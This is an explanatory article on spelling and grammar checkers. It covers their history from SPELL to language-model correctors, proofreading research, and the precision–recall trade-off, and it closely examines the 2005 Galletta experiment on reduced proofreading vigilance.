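# Spelling and grammar checkers and the loss of proofreading vigilance

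## How checkers work and what proofreading demands

A spelling or grammar checker is software that searches a text for errors and marks them or proposes changes. In the sentence "Nkechi recieved there reply on Monday", a simple spelling checker underlines "Nkechi" and "recieved" but not "there". The line under "recieved" correctly marks a misspelling. The unmarked "there" is a false negative, an error the checker missed. The writer meant "their", but "there" is also a correctly spelled word, so the mistake is called a valid-word error. The line under "Nkechi" is a false alarm, or false positive, because the name is correct but missing from the software's word list.

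A checker saves the writer work when it correctly marks an error. A false alarm takes a moment to consider and does harm only if the writer acts on it. An error the checker misses should leave the writer no worse off than having no checker, provided the writer still reads as carefully as before. A few small experiments suggest that people often read less carefully when they use a checker.

### From a separate pass to constant marking

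By his own account, Les Earnest wrote the first spelling checker at MIT between 1959 and 1963, as part of a program that recognised cursive handwriting. In 1966 he moved on to the easier problem of checking ordinary text files. The manual for *SPELL*, a program by Ralph Gorin of the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, illustrates what checking then involved. The writer finished a draft and gave the program the file. For each word it did not recognise, the program printed the line and waited for a decision: accept the word once, add it to the dictionary, or replace it. The result was a second, corrected file. Checking was a separate stage of the work that someone had to choose to begin.

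SPELL also had a primitive form of autocorrect, software that replaces what the writer typed without asking first. Once the user had corrected a misspelling, the program fixed later occurrences by itself and printed a notice each time.

Microsoft Word made both kinds of help part of typing. Neowin's *Thank Microsoft for autocorrect* dates the AutoCorrect feature to Word 6.0, in 1993. According to Hardcore Software's *036. Fancy Wizard and Red Squiggles*, an online history of Microsoft's Office products, the feature grew out of Word's neglected "glossary", which expanded an abbreviation into a longer phrase when the writer pressed F3. A member of the team saw that the spacebar, which people press after every word anyway, could trigger the expansion instead. He then added common typing errors to the glossary, so that "teh" turned into "the" before most writers noticed the mistake.

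The wavy underline seems to have come slightly later. Microsoft's *In memory of the man who put red and green squiggles* (2026) credits it to Tony Krueger, a programmer on Word, and a comment on Hardcore Software by the development lead of Word 95 links the red squiggle to that release. With underlining on by default, marks appear before the writer has finished the sentence, and the writer never has to decide to check. The newest assistants use large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next. These assistants propose whole rewritten sentences, so a single click can make several changes.

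### How a checker reaches a verdict

The most popular way to find misspellings, according to *Spellchecking by computer*, is to look up every word in a dictionary and treat the missing ones as errors. The dictionary is just a list of spellings, without definitions. Early machines had too little memory for a full list, so programmers stored words such as "compute" and wrote rules to strip the endings from "computing" or "computability" before looking them up. A few systems used no dictionary. Mitton, in *Spellcheckers*, describes one from 1975 that counted the three-letter sequences in a document and listed the words with the most unusual ones. It could pick out "exmination" because hardly any other word contains "exm" or "xmi". Both methods check each word in isolation, so they accept "there" even when it is the wrong word for the sentence.

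A grammar checker labels each word with its part of speech and compares the sequence of labels with what English normally allows. In Mitton's example, "Please complete the from in capitals", every word is in the dictionary, but the checker flags the error because an article is very unlikely to be followed by two prepositions. The same method cannot detect the error in "We had thirty minuets for lunch", because the sentence is grammatical and only its meaning is wrong.

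Statistical checkers ask instead whether some other sentence would have been more likely. A system from 1991 that Mitton describes had a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a table giving the probability of each word after any two others. Multiplying these gives a figure for a whole sentence:

P(sentence) ≈ P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₙ | wₙ₋₂, wₙ₋₁)

For "The thief licked the lock", the program calculated the probability of the sentence and of every variant that differed by one typing slip, such as those with "liked", "kicked" or "picked" in place of "licked". If a variant was much more probable, the program offered it as a correction. Later systems used the same idea with more data, in one case counts of word sequences from about a trillion words of web text. The 1991 table covered only two words at a time, but a language model can use the whole passage as context. The model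 produces a likely version of the sentence and suggests changes where that version differs from the draft.

All these methods use only the text itself. The writer also knows what the text was meant to say, which should be a large advantage in finding errors that software misses.

### Reading for errors without software

Proofreading is a search for rare errors. Nearly every word in a finished draft is correct, so the reader has to keep inspecting correct words to find the few that are wrong. Vigilance is the sustained attention that this search requires.

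Ordinary reading skill interferes with proofreading because skilled readers do not look at every word. *Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) reviews the eye-tracking research. The eyes rest on a spot for roughly a quarter of a second, then jump about eight letters. In one experiment, readers looked directly at 83% of content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives) but only 38% of function words such as articles and conjunctions. Most of that gap seems to arise because function words are short and common. When other researchers matched the two kinds for length and frequency, readers skipped about 17% of each. Readers use context to fill in what they skip, and so supply the word that should be there.

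Harris and Perfetti (2016), in *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, measured how many errors readers miss without software. They gave students a red pen and a 14-page biography of Al Gore containing 40 misspellings, 10 accidentally doubled words and 10 missing words. Each misspelling changed one vowel without affecting the pronunciation, as in "conferm". The students knew which three kinds of error to look for and that they would be asked about the content afterward. The 71 students included in the results found 83% of the misspellings, 48% of the doubled words and 52% of the missing words. Like software, they also raised false alarms, marking an average of between two and three correctly spelled words as wrong.

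Playing down proofreading in the instructions changed the results more than stressing it did. A second group, told to put finding errors first, did about as well as the first on misspellings (84%) and slightly better on other errors. A third group believed the study was about comprehension and saw only a note asking them to circle any typos they noticed. They found 71% of the misspellings and about a third of the doubled and missing words. These figures exclude 14 people who circled nothing.

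The same experiments directly tested whether predictability affects how well readers catch errors. Each misspelled word followed a phrase that made it either easy or hard to guess. For example, "systim" came after "solar" in one version and after "cosmos" in another. In the first group, readers caught about 86% of the misspellings in hard-to-guess words and 80% in easy ones. The difference was small but ran in the same direction in all three groups, though the statistical support was weaker in the later two. Harris and Perfetti interpret this to mean that people identify a predictable word faster and look at it less closely.

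Errors that a dictionary cannot catch are also somewhat harder for people to catch. In the larger of Burgoyne's two experiments, 100 students each proofread an essay of about 500 words into which a program had put 20 errors. They found 88% of the non-words (such as "nofes" for "notes") and 83% of the valid-word errors (such as "like" for "life"). They found 82% of the errors in function words and 91% of those in content words. Both software and unaided readers are therefore more likely to miss a wrong word when it is short, common and correctly spelled.

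These rates probably overstate how many errors an ordinary writer would catch. Burgoyne's students had an error about every 25 words and knew that the errors had been planted, and Harris and Perfetti's had one every five or six lines. Harris and Perfetti suspected that a longer text with the same number of errors would have lowered attention, but they did not test this. Someone rereading a nearly clean report has much less reason to expect another mistake. People also judge their own proofreading poorly. In *Metacognition and proofreading* (2019), younger and older adults detected errors equally well, and both groups were overconfident.

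### Is one's own text harder?

There is only limited evidence for the common belief that writers miss more errors in their own work because they remember the sentence they intended and read that instead. Burgoyne recounts a 1993 study in which two psychologists reported that students found about 20% fewer errors in essays they had just written than in other students' essays that they had read beforehand. Each group had only ten students. The disadvantage disappeared after a two-week gap, which suggested that the cause was extreme familiarity rather than authorship. Moderate familiarity, if anything, seemed to help, because students did slightly better on someone else's essay when they had already read a clean copy.

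Burgoyne tried to repeat the result with larger groups and eye tracking. In the first experiment, the result was reversed. Students proofreading their own fresh essays found 89% of the errors, against 83% for those with a stranger's essay, a difference just short of statistical significance. They looked less thoroughly, with fewer fixations and longer jumps, as the theory predicts, but they did not miss more errors. In the second experiment, Burgoyne had half the students study the essay for five minutes first, to make it overfamiliar. Those who had studied their own essay found 83% of the errors, against 89% for those who had studied someone else's, again just short of significance. Among students who had not studied the essay first, the difference was negligible.

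Across all four comparisons, Burgoyne estimated that people do worse on their own text by 0.11 of a standard deviation (95% confidence interval: 0.58 worse to 0.35 better). This range is compatible with a real handicap, no handicap, or a modest advantage, so the belief in a handicap may be true but is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

These experiments did not cover errors that writers make because they do not know the correct form. Burgoyne's team corrected the students' own mistakes before planting new ones, and avoided pairs like "there" and "their" because some students do not know the difference, so the experiments measured only overlooked errors. A writer who wrongly believes "there" is correct will not find the mistake by rereading, but another reader might.

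### When the writer depends on the marks

Most of the terms for what can happen when software helps a person search for errors come from research on pilots, radar operators and radiologists. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, count spell-checkers among "alerting systems", along with collision warnings and hospital monitors. The user of such a system can see the raw material, which in proofreading is the text, and the software draws attention to parts of it.

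An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the tool gave no warning, such as leaving a mistaken "there" in place because the checker didn't underline it. A commission error is a wrong action taken because the tool suggested it, such as changing "Nkechi" to whatever word the checker offers. Complacency means checking less carefully than one would without the tool, because one trusts the tool to do the checking. Alberdi and colleagues point out that researchers don't agree on exactly what complacency is or how to measure it, and that using the term blames the user before anyone has examined the tool. Vigilance can also fall for reasons other than complacency.

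Alberdi and colleagues also use Meyer's distinction between compliance, which is acting on a warning, and reliance, which is not acting because there is no warning. Both are often sensible. A writer who accepts the correction "received" complies, and one who doesn't look up an unmarked "Monday" relies, and the text is right in both cases. Complying with a false alarm produces a commission error, and relying on the checker when it has missed an error produces an omission error. A writer may have one habit without the other, and question every underline but never look hard at a sentence that has none.

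Reliance is the harder of the two to observe because it leaves no trace on the page. Meyer's definition requires that the person refrain from acting because there was no warning, but people also miss many errors when they use no software. Overlooking a missing word with the checker on is therefore weak evidence of reliance, since Harris and Perfetti's students overlooked about half of the missing words on paper. To show that the checker made a difference, an experimenter has to give the same text to people working with and without it and compare the errors each group misses.

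## The errors checkers miss and the false alarms they raise

A spelling checker that only looks words up in a dictionary accepts any real word, even the wrong one. *Spellchecking by computer* gives the example "The wether was glorious", where the writer meant "weather". A wether is a castrated ram, so a checker whose dictionary includes the word leaves the error unmarked, while one with a smaller dictionary that omits it would underline the word.

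Adding a word to a checker's dictionary ends the false alarms on correct uses of that word, but it also gives misspellings one more word to match. Researchers have disagreed about how large the dictionary should be. James Peterson's *A note on undetected typing errors* (1986) recommended small word lists tailored to the topic, so that fewer typing errors would slip through. Three years later, Damerau and Mays found that a rare word in a text is far more likely to be spelled correctly than to be a misspelling of another word. Mitton favoured large dictionaries because of this finding, with exceptions for words such as "cant" and "wont", which are usually "can't" and "won't" without the apostrophe. Neither policy helps with "there" typed for "their", because any usable dictionary must include both words.

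Peterson estimated that as many as 16% of typing errors produce another real word, though *Combining Trigram-based and Feature-based Methods for Context-Sensitive Spelling Correction* (Golding and Schabes, 1996) gives his figure as 15%. The risk is much higher for short words, which are common in ordinary prose. A slip in "sat" easily produces "set", "sit" or "sad", while a slip in "antirrhinum" almost never produces another word.

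People who are unsure of a spelling produce real-word errors more often than people whose fingers slip. In *Spelling checkers, spelling correctors and the misspellings of poor spellers*, Mitton (1987) collected about 4,000 errors from the free writing of British pupils near school-leaving age, and 40% of them were real words. Usually the pupil seemed to know both spellings and had picked the wrong one. When pupils got a function word wrong, they wrote a different function word 80% of the time, as in "He name was Mrs Williams". Mitton also found word-division errors, such as "a way" for "away", in which both halves pass the dictionary test.

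The share of misspellings that are real words differs in other collections of writing. In a set of essays from the testing company ETS, Flor and Futagi (2013) counted 21,142 misspellings that were not words and 3,393 that were, so real words made up about 14% of the total. Golding and Schabes cite studies with shares from 25% to more than 50%. The share evidently depends on who is writing and on what the researchers count as a misspelling.

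Whatever share of a writer's errors are real words at the start, that share rises once the writer has corrected the words a checker underlines. If Mitton's pupils had run a dictionary check and corrected every underlined word, they would have removed about 2,400 of their 4,000 errors. The remaining 1,600 would all have been real words, which a dictionary check does not underline.

### Choosing between confusable words

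A common way to catch valid-word errors from their context treats writing as a message sent through a noisy channel that occasionally garbles a word. For each word c that the writer might have meant, the program calculates

P(c in this context) × P(typed form given c)

and picks the c with the highest result. The first factor measures how well the word fits the sentence. The second is the probability that someone who meant c would have typed what is on the page.

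The 1991 program that compared "The thief licked the lock" with similar sentences worked this way. The figures below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Word the writer may have meant | P(word in this context) | P("licked" typed given that word) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| licked | 0.00001 | 0.99 | 0.0000099 |
| picked | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| liked | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |

The product for "picked" is about twice the product for "licked", so the program proposes "picked". If typing slips were ten times rarer, the product for "picked" would drop to 0.000002, below the product for "licked", and the program would miss the error in the same sentence.

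The expected error rate acts as an alerting threshold, setting how suspicious a word must look before the checker marks it. The 1991 experiment used rates from 0.1 down to 0.0001. At high rates, the program made many corrections, and a lot of them were wrong. At low rates, its corrections were nearly always right, but it missed many errors.

Golding and Schabes narrowed the problem to lists of words that people confuse, such as "peace" and "piece" or "than" and "then". When the words were different parts of speech, their program relied on grammar. Otherwise, it used nearby words and short phrases. For instance, "milk" within ten words favours "dairy" over "diary", while "in his" immediately before favours "diary". The program made a change only if the new word was sufficiently more probable than the original.

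They trained the program, Tribayes, on four-fifths of the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American prose, and tested it on the rest. To create errors, they replaced each correct word with the others in its set. They put the same sentences through the grammar checker in Microsoft Word 7.0 and accepted every suggestion. The table gives four of their 18 sets.

| Words | Word: correct uses left alone | Word: errors fixed | Tribayes: correct uses left alone | Tribayes: errors fixed |
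|---|---|---|---|---|
| their, there, they're | 98.8% | 59.8% | 99.4% | 87.6% |
| than, then | 100% | 22.2% | 97.9% | 85.8% |
| passed, past | 37.8% | 86.5% | 100% | 92.4% |
| principal, principle | 11.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 73.5% |

Word's checker rarely flagged "than" or "then", but it flagged nearly every "principal" or "principle", whether or not it was correct. It had no check for six of the sets of confusable words, including "quiet" and "quite". In "Be sure it's out when you leave", it suggested changing "it's" to "its". After the experimenters accepted the change, it suggested changing the word back to "it's".

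Even the good scores look worse on realistic text, because writers usually get these words right, and false alarms make up a larger share of a checker's changes when there are fewer mistakes to fix. Suppose someone uses "their", "there" and "they're" 1,000 times and makes 10 mistakes. At the rates in the table, Tribayes would fix about nine of the mistakes and introduce about six new ones. Word would fix six and introduce twelve. Two-thirds of Word's changes would be wrong, although it leaves 98.8% of correct uses alone.

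Programs trained on real text also learn its mistakes. *BNC! Handle with care! Spelling and tagging errors in the BNC* describes an attempt to teach a checker the difference between "lose" and "loose" using the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English. The corpus appeared to contain 159 uses of "loose" as a verb. Well over half were not verbs, more than half of the rest were misspellings of "lose", and only about 15% of the total were genuine uses of the verb.

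### Precision, recall and what caution costs

Researchers summarise a checker's two kinds of failure with two percentages. Precision is the share of its changes that are right. Recall is the share of the real errors that it corrects. False alarms lower precision, and unmarked errors lower recall. The usual way to combine them in grammar correction is the F0.5 score, which gives precision more weight:

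F0.5 = (1.25 × precision × recall) / (0.25 × precision + recall)

Consider two checkers working on a text with 100 errors. A cautious one makes 50 changes, of which 40 are right, so its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. An eager one makes 200 changes, of which 80 are right, so its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. The cautious checker has the higher F0.5 score, 0.67 against 0.44, because F0.5 gives more weight to precision than to recall. Yet it leaves 60 errors in the text, while the eager one leaves 20.

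There are good reasons to prefer caution. *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) points out that needless changes make a tool unpleasant to use. Karpo and Chernodub (2026), in *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections*, add that learners benefit most from small corrections that preserve their intended meaning. Both arguments concern the changes a checker makes. The harm done by the 60 errors it leaves depends on whether the writer will find them unaided, which F0.5 does not measure. If writers search less carefully where there are no marks, the score favours leaving the errors they are least likely to catch.

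### From Word 2003 to language models

Daniel Kies, a teacher who evaluated grammar checkers for about twenty years, ran the best-known test of an older one. According to a 2005 account, he tried Word 2003 on 20 common kinds of error in college writing. The program detected six and gave wrong advice for two of them.

Kies took his 20 errors from a survey of American student essays. In *evaluating grammar checkers* (2009), a developer of the checker LanguageTool objected that the first item, a missing comma after an introductory phrase, is often not a mistake, and that the second, a pronoun with an unclear reference, was beyond the language technology of the time. The developer added that people writing in a second language make different errors and need checkers more. Kies replied that progress needs some yardstick and that the list was the closest he could find for English.

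Six out of 20 is also hard to interpret as a success rate because each type of error counts as one item in the test, even though the missing comma was more than eleven times as common in the survey as confusion of "its" and "it's". A checker could pass or fail several items with little effect on the number of errors left in an actual essay. The result fairly indicates that Word 2003 missed a lot, but it is too old and too coarse to be a guide to current software.

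By 2021 the figures were considerably better. Moon (2021), in *Evaluating Corrective Feedback Generated by an AI-Powered Online Grammar Checker*, found that Grammarly detected more than 65% of the errors in essays by students at an online university. It was particularly good with articles and prepositions.

Earlier correctors tended to change too little, but a language model asked to correct a sentence often also replaces words and reorders clauses that were already right. Researchers call this over-correction. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) distinguishes minimal editing, which changes only what is needed to make a text grammatical, from fluency editing, which aims to make it sound native. Much over-correction is fluency editing that the user didn't request.

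Karpo and Chernodub measured the problem in 2026 with models that included the strongest then available from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They tested the models on essays by learners of English and compared the results with human annotators' corrections. When told only to fix all grammatical and spelling errors, Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 51.1% of the errors, and 57.6% of its changes were right. When told to make minimal edits and not to paraphrase, it corrected 30.7% of the errors, and 70.2% of its changes were right. For every 100 errors in the essays, the stricter prompt prevented about 25 unwanted changes but also about 20 correct ones.

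More elaborate prompts can raise precision with a smaller loss of recall. On a separate test set, Google's Gemini 3.1-Pro had a precision of about 53% with a plain prompt. With detailed rules, worked examples and 15 sentences submitted at a time, it reached 82.3% and an F0.5 of 78.3, almost level with the best single model trained specially for the task. Recall, inferred from the scores, fell from about 74% to about 66%. This was the best result from an ordinary commercial model, but it left about a third of the errors uncorrected, and nearly a fifth of the model's changes did not match the annotators' corrections.

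Simply putting more sentences in a prompt led Gemini 3.1-Pro to edit a smaller share of them. It left 33.8% unchanged when given one sentence at a time and 50.5% when given 120 at once. Precision rose and recall fell, as they would with a higher alerting threshold. The test sentences were unrelated to each other, so results might differ for a continuous report, but a person who pastes in a whole document may well get fewer corrections per page than one who works sentence by sentence.

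Other researchers adjust the balance deliberately. *Edit-level Majority Voting* describes running a model several times and keeping only the changes that enough runs agree on. Raising the agreement threshold leaves only the edits the model makes most consistently. *Leveraging What's Overfixed* (2025) describes making a model over-correct on purpose to catch more errors, then removing the unnecessary changes in a second step.

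All these percentages need some care. If the annotators overlooked an error, a model that fixes it is marked wrong, which lowers its measured precision. Karpo and Chernodub also warn that the models' training data may have included some of the public essays, which would inflate their scores. Learners' essays also contain many errors. On a nearly clean draft by a fluent writer, a model that tends to polish correct text would have few errors to fix but just as many chances to make needless changes, so its precision would probably be lower.

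### When a correction changes the meaning

Precision weights all wrong changes equally, so an unnecessary synonym lowers a model's score as much as a reversed claim does, though only the reversed claim could embarrass the writer.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examined changes in meaning directly. Three smaller commercial models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, under various instructions, including to fix only the grammar. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready for the cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready, so the sentence contradicted itself.

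To compare whole essays, the researchers converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The models' edits moved the essays further than the students' own revisions had, and generally in the same direction. This happened even when the models were instructed to make minimal edits, and those edits also cut the number of pronouns by 31% to 56%.

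The models had received an expert's comments on each essay, which may partly explain the extra changes, since comments about claims and evidence invite more than grammar fixes. But the changes in emotional vocabulary were larger without the comments. A more serious limitation is that embedding distance cannot distinguish a reversed claim from a stiffer tone. The experiment is good evidence that models asked for grammar corrections may make other changes too. It is much weaker evidence about how often they reverse an argument, particularly for larger or newer models.

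### Wrong words in college essays

If checkers remove misspellings but leave or even introduce wrong words, the effect should be visible in people's writing. Two surveys of first-year college essays in the United States allow a rough comparison.

In the mid-1980s Robert Connors and Andrea Lunsford had coders count the errors in 3,000 papers, nearly all written before students used word processors. Misspellings were about three times as common as any other error, so the researchers set them aside for a separate study. Wrong words ranked fourth among the remaining errors. Lunsford and Lunsford, in *Mistakes Are a Fact of Life* (2008), repeated the count with 877 papers, almost all of them word-processed. Spelling had dropped to fifth place, with 6.5% of all errors, and wrong words had risen to first, with 13.7%. Many of the remaining misspellings were homonyms and proper names, which a spell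 checker's dictionary handles poorly.

The essays had also grown from an average of 422 words to 1,038, so rates are more informative than ranks. Wrong words rose from about 1.8 to 3.4 per thousand words. Misspellings fell to 1.6 per thousand, from roughly 8 if "three times as common" is taken literally.

Part of the increase in wrong words comes from a change in how errors were counted. The first survey had a separate category for wrong or missing prepositions, but coders in the second counted some of these as wrong words. Adding the two categories gives about 3.0 errors per thousand words in the 1980s and between 3.4 and 4.0 in the later survey, a much smaller rise. The students and their assignments had also changed. The second survey included papers that were obviously by second-language writers, which the first had excluded, and assignments had shifted from personal stories to arguments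 and research papers, which call for less familiar vocabulary.

Lunsford and Lunsford nevertheless thought that many of the wrong words came from spell-checker suggestions. Their example is a student who wanted "frantic" but ended up with "fanatic", the kind of replacement often called a Cupertino. Macmillan's *Spell Checkers and Wrong-Word Errors*, a writing-handbook page, adds that the student had typed "fantic" and that "fanatic" was the checker's first suggestion. It calls checkers "partly to blame" for wrong words in general. Macmillan's *The Top Twenty* attributes "some (or many)" of them to checkers.

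That vagueness is appropriate, because the researchers had only the finished papers and had to guess how each word got there. They also suspected causes that don't require a checker, such as careless use of a thesaurus ("artistic" for "aesthetic") and confusion of similar sounds ("concur" for "conclude").

The surveys give a rough upper limit on the damage. Even if checkers caused the whole increase in wrong words, they added about 1.6 errors per thousand words on the less favourable count, while misspellings fell by around six per thousand. Checkers probably caused much of that fall, though the move from handwriting to typing makes their exact share impossible to determine. But a wrong word can do more harm than a misspelling, since most readers understand "recieved" at once and may be misled by "fanatic".

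The cause of an error is hardest to determine when the checker did nothing. One student wrote "begging" for "beginning", which Lunsford and Lunsford attributed to a failure to proofread. The student may have skipped proofreading because the page had no underlines, or may never have intended to reread it.

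## The 2005 experiment on verbal skill and Microsoft Word

In 2005 Dennis Galletta of the University of Pittsburgh, with Alexandra Durcikova, Andrea Everard and Brian Jones, published the best-known experiment comparing people who edit the same text with and without a checker. They found that the checker helped students correct the errors it marked but also led them to introduce errors into correct text. When they used the checker, students with better verbal scores lost their advantage in finding the errors it missed.

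### One letter, with and without marks

The team ran a pilot with 20 people to refine the letter and the task. The main experiment had 65 participants, 33 undergraduates and 32 graduate students. All edited the same business letter in Microsoft Word 2003, 37 with the spelling and grammar checker on and 28 with it off.

The researchers measured verbal skill using admission-test scores, which they took from university records with the students' permission. Undergraduates' SAT verbal scores ranged from 460 to 720, with a median of 570. Graduate students' scores on the GMAT, the usual test for business schools, ranged from 21 to 44, with a median of 34. The researchers divided each set of students at its median, which gave them 33 students with stronger verbal skills and 32 with weaker ones.

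The letter held 15 planted items: five real errors that Word marked, five false alarms, and five real errors that Word left unmarked, such as "role" in "Go ahead with the complete role-out". CBS News' *Spell-Check Crutch Curtails Correctness*, a report on an early version of the experiment, quotes a sentence about a job candidate, Michael Bales, with both a false alarm and an unmarked error: "Bales has proven himself in similar rolls." Word treated the surname as a plural and suggested changing "has" to "have". It did not mark "rolls", which should have been "roles".

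For each kind of item, the researchers counted how many were wrong in the letter the student handed back, giving a score from zero to five, where lower was better. An item was wrong if the student left in a real error or changed correct text that the checker had flagged. This was a poor checker, with precision and recall both at 50%. Half of its ten marks were right, and it marked half of the ten real errors.

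### Results for the three kinds of item

Both groups fixed more of the errors that the checker marked correctly when it was on. With it off, the weaker students left far more of these errors in the letter than the stronger students did. With it on, the researchers could not detect a difference between the groups. They had predicted this, expecting the stronger students to gain less because they would find most of these errors by themselves.

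On false alarms, both groups did considerably worse with the checker on, because they changed correct text that Word had flagged. The researchers had predicted that only the weaker students would do worse, since a good writer should recognise bad advice, but they found no reliable difference between stronger and weaker students.

Most surprisingly, turning the checker on hurt the stronger students more than the weaker ones when it came to finding unmarked errors. The researchers had expected both groups to miss more of these errors, but they thought the weaker students would be affected more because they would put more faith in text without underlines. With the checker off, the stronger students were much better than the weaker students at finding unmarked errors and had the best scores in the experiment. With it on, they missed about twice as many and did no better than the weaker group.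 The checker and verbal skill each had a statistically significant effect, and so did the interaction between them.

Nobody could leave more than five unmarked errors, so if the average doubled, it rose by at most two and a half. The researchers showed their averages in charts but not in the text, which describes the increase as "twice" in one place and "nearly twice" in another.

Graduate students and undergraduates performed similarly; a gap as large as the one between them would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.33). The researchers therefore thought the effects were probably common outside their sample too, but their evidence for this was limited because both groups were students, apparently from the same university.

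### How the researchers explained the surprise

The team had set out to warn people with weaker verbal skills that using a checker takes some skill, but came to think that everyone needed the warning. They thought the stronger students relied too much on the software and stopped looking for errors themselves, partly because they trusted it and partly because proofreading is tedious.

To support the first reason, Galletta's team cited research on how much people believe computers, including a study in which drivers kept trusting a car navigation system even when it was wrong as much as 30% of the time. For the second reason, they cited a study of software that recommended television programmes. Viewers thought it worked well when it suggested programmes they had already seen, and thought it had failed when it suggested unfamiliar ones. That study's researchers concluded that people dislike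 being challenged by a system. Galletta's team reasoned that writers might likewise welcome a page without underlines, because it lets them believe the work is finished.

This comparison is fairly loose. Choosing a programme is a matter of taste, and neither study involved a search for errors. The team's point about feedback is more persuasive. When a checker misses an error, it shows nothing, so the writer finds out only if somebody else points it out. Until then, the writer doesn't learn the right word or discover that the checker can be wrong. A bad suggestion is at least visible, and an absurd one may make the writer wary.

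Galletta gave a plainer explanation to The Daily Northwestern, a student newspaper, saying that people are in a hurry, are overconfident and make mistakes, and that the software isn't perfect. The software's imperfections were built into the letter. The experiment did not measure hurry, confidence or trust, and other explanations fit the scores. For instance, the underlines may have drawn attention away from the rest of the page.

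### The 2003 version and its impossible averages

The team presented an earlier version, *Cognitive fit and an intelligent agent for a word processor* (Galletta, Everard and colleagues, 2003), at a conference in January 2003. According to the abstract, they tested 33 undergraduates on a text with five each of the same three kinds of item, and measured skill by verbal SAT scores. They hypothesized that the checker would improve performance overall, that better English would improve it too, and that the checker would help students with better English more than the others. They reported that the data supported all three hypotheses "in general", and warned that such software could make non-experts perform worse.

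Two months later, newspapers and broadcasters reported nearly the opposite. CNN's *Study*, an Associated Press story, gave these average numbers of errors for the same number of undergraduates:

| Verbal SAT score | Checker off | Checker on |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 5 | 16 |
| Lower | 12.3 | 17 |

If these figures are right, the checker made both groups perform worse, especially the stronger students. This contradicts the first and third hypotheses.

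The figures also don't fit the test, because a letter with 15 planted items cannot produce an average of 16 or 17 wrong items. The average of 12.3 is odd too. Only ten of the items were real errors, so the weaker students with the checker off would have had to miss all ten and also wrongly change, on average, more than two of the five correct passages, with no false alarms to prompt them.

The scorers may have also counted other mistakes, including any that the students introduced. One bad suggestion can lead to another, as in the 2005 paper's example of "Multiple regression was run", which refers to a single statistical analysis. Word proposed "regressions" and, once the writer accepted that, proposed changing "was" to "were". The result, "Multiple regressions were run", is grammatical but means that there were several analyses. If each altered word counted as an error, a student could make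 more than 15. The letter may also have contained more errors than the 15 planted items, or somebody may have made a mistake in passing the numbers to the press.

The reporter probably didn't introduce any mistake. The Daily Northwestern interviewed Galletta separately and printed the same four averages, though both stories could have taken them from the university's press release. Galletta also keeps a copy of the CNN story on his own website, with the figures uncorrected. In the 2005 paper, the researchers analysed each kind of item separately and gave no combined total, so the discrepancy remains unresolved. The rise from 5 to 16 is therefore not a reliable measure of how much harm a checker does.

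The third hypothesis is just as hard to reconcile with the later paper. In 2005 the checker did not help the stronger students more on any kind of item. Compared with the weaker students, they gained less from correct marks, lost about as much from false alarms, and lost more on unmarked errors.

The two reports probably share their data. Both describe 33 undergraduates, the same test scores and the same five items of each kind. *Publicity Can Help*, Galletta's page about his press coverage, lists the March 2003 stories under the study published in *Communications of the ACM*, which is the 2005 paper. The team seems to have added 32 graduate students to the original 33 undergraduates. However, Word 2003 went on sale in October 2003, months after the conference, so the first students must have used an older version. Either the team recruited another 33 undergraduates or the 2005 paper gives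 the newer version for everyone. If the undergraduates are the same people, the 2003 report is a conflicting description of about half the data in the 2005 paper, rather than a separate experiment that confirms it.

The averages reported in the press spread much more widely than the paper. Galletta lists several dozen outlets that covered the story, including ABC, *Business Week* and radio stations in Canada, and regrets that most of the articles left out his co-authors. CBS News quoted an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University who found the results telling, despite the small sample, because they were so dramatic. However, they seemed dramatic largely because of the averages that don't add up.

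### How much the design can bear

The comparison of unmarked errors is the most valuable part of the experiment. Every student's text contained the same five errors, with no marks on them. If students with the checker on left more of these errors in place, and the groups were otherwise alike, the checker must have changed how they read.

It is harder to judge whether the groups were alike. The researchers checked the students' backgrounds and found no unexpected differences that could explain the results, but they did not say how they decided who would work with the checker on. The groups were also small. If each condition had roughly equal numbers of stronger and weaker students, the main finding compares about 14 strong students without the checker to 18 or 19 with it. A few unusually careful readers among the 14 could have produced much of the difference. The significance test makes chance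 alone an unlikely explanation, but with groups this small, the estimate of the checker's effect is rough.

A simpler possible explanation is that the stronger students lost more because they had more room to get worse. Someone who doesn't know that "role-out" should be "roll-out" will miss the error whether the checker is on or off. If the weaker students already missed most of the five errors without the checker, it could not make them miss many more. The result would then still show that the checker made good proofreaders less effective, but not that they trusted it more than weaker ones did.

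Dividing the students at the median adds to the uncertainty. It put students with nearly identical verbal SAT scores, such as 560 and 580, in different groups, and treated scores of 580 and 720 as equal. The researchers could have used the scores themselves to see whether the loss grew steadily with skill or came from a few students near the top. The labels are also relative. The national average on the verbal SAT was a little over 500 at the time, so the "low verbals" probably included some above-average students, and the experiment provides little evidence about people who struggle with writing.

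All the students worked on the same letter, so the results depend on its five unmarked errors as much as on the 65 students. The statistical tests allow for chance differences between students, but not for the choice of errors. Besides "role-out" and "rolls", the known examples are "please fined attached" and "Web sight", which CBS News quotes from the 2003 version. In all four, the wrong word sounds like the right one. Other kinds of error, such as a missing "not" or a wrong date, might have given a different result. Context-sensitive checkers have improved since then, and a current one would probably mark "please fined attached".

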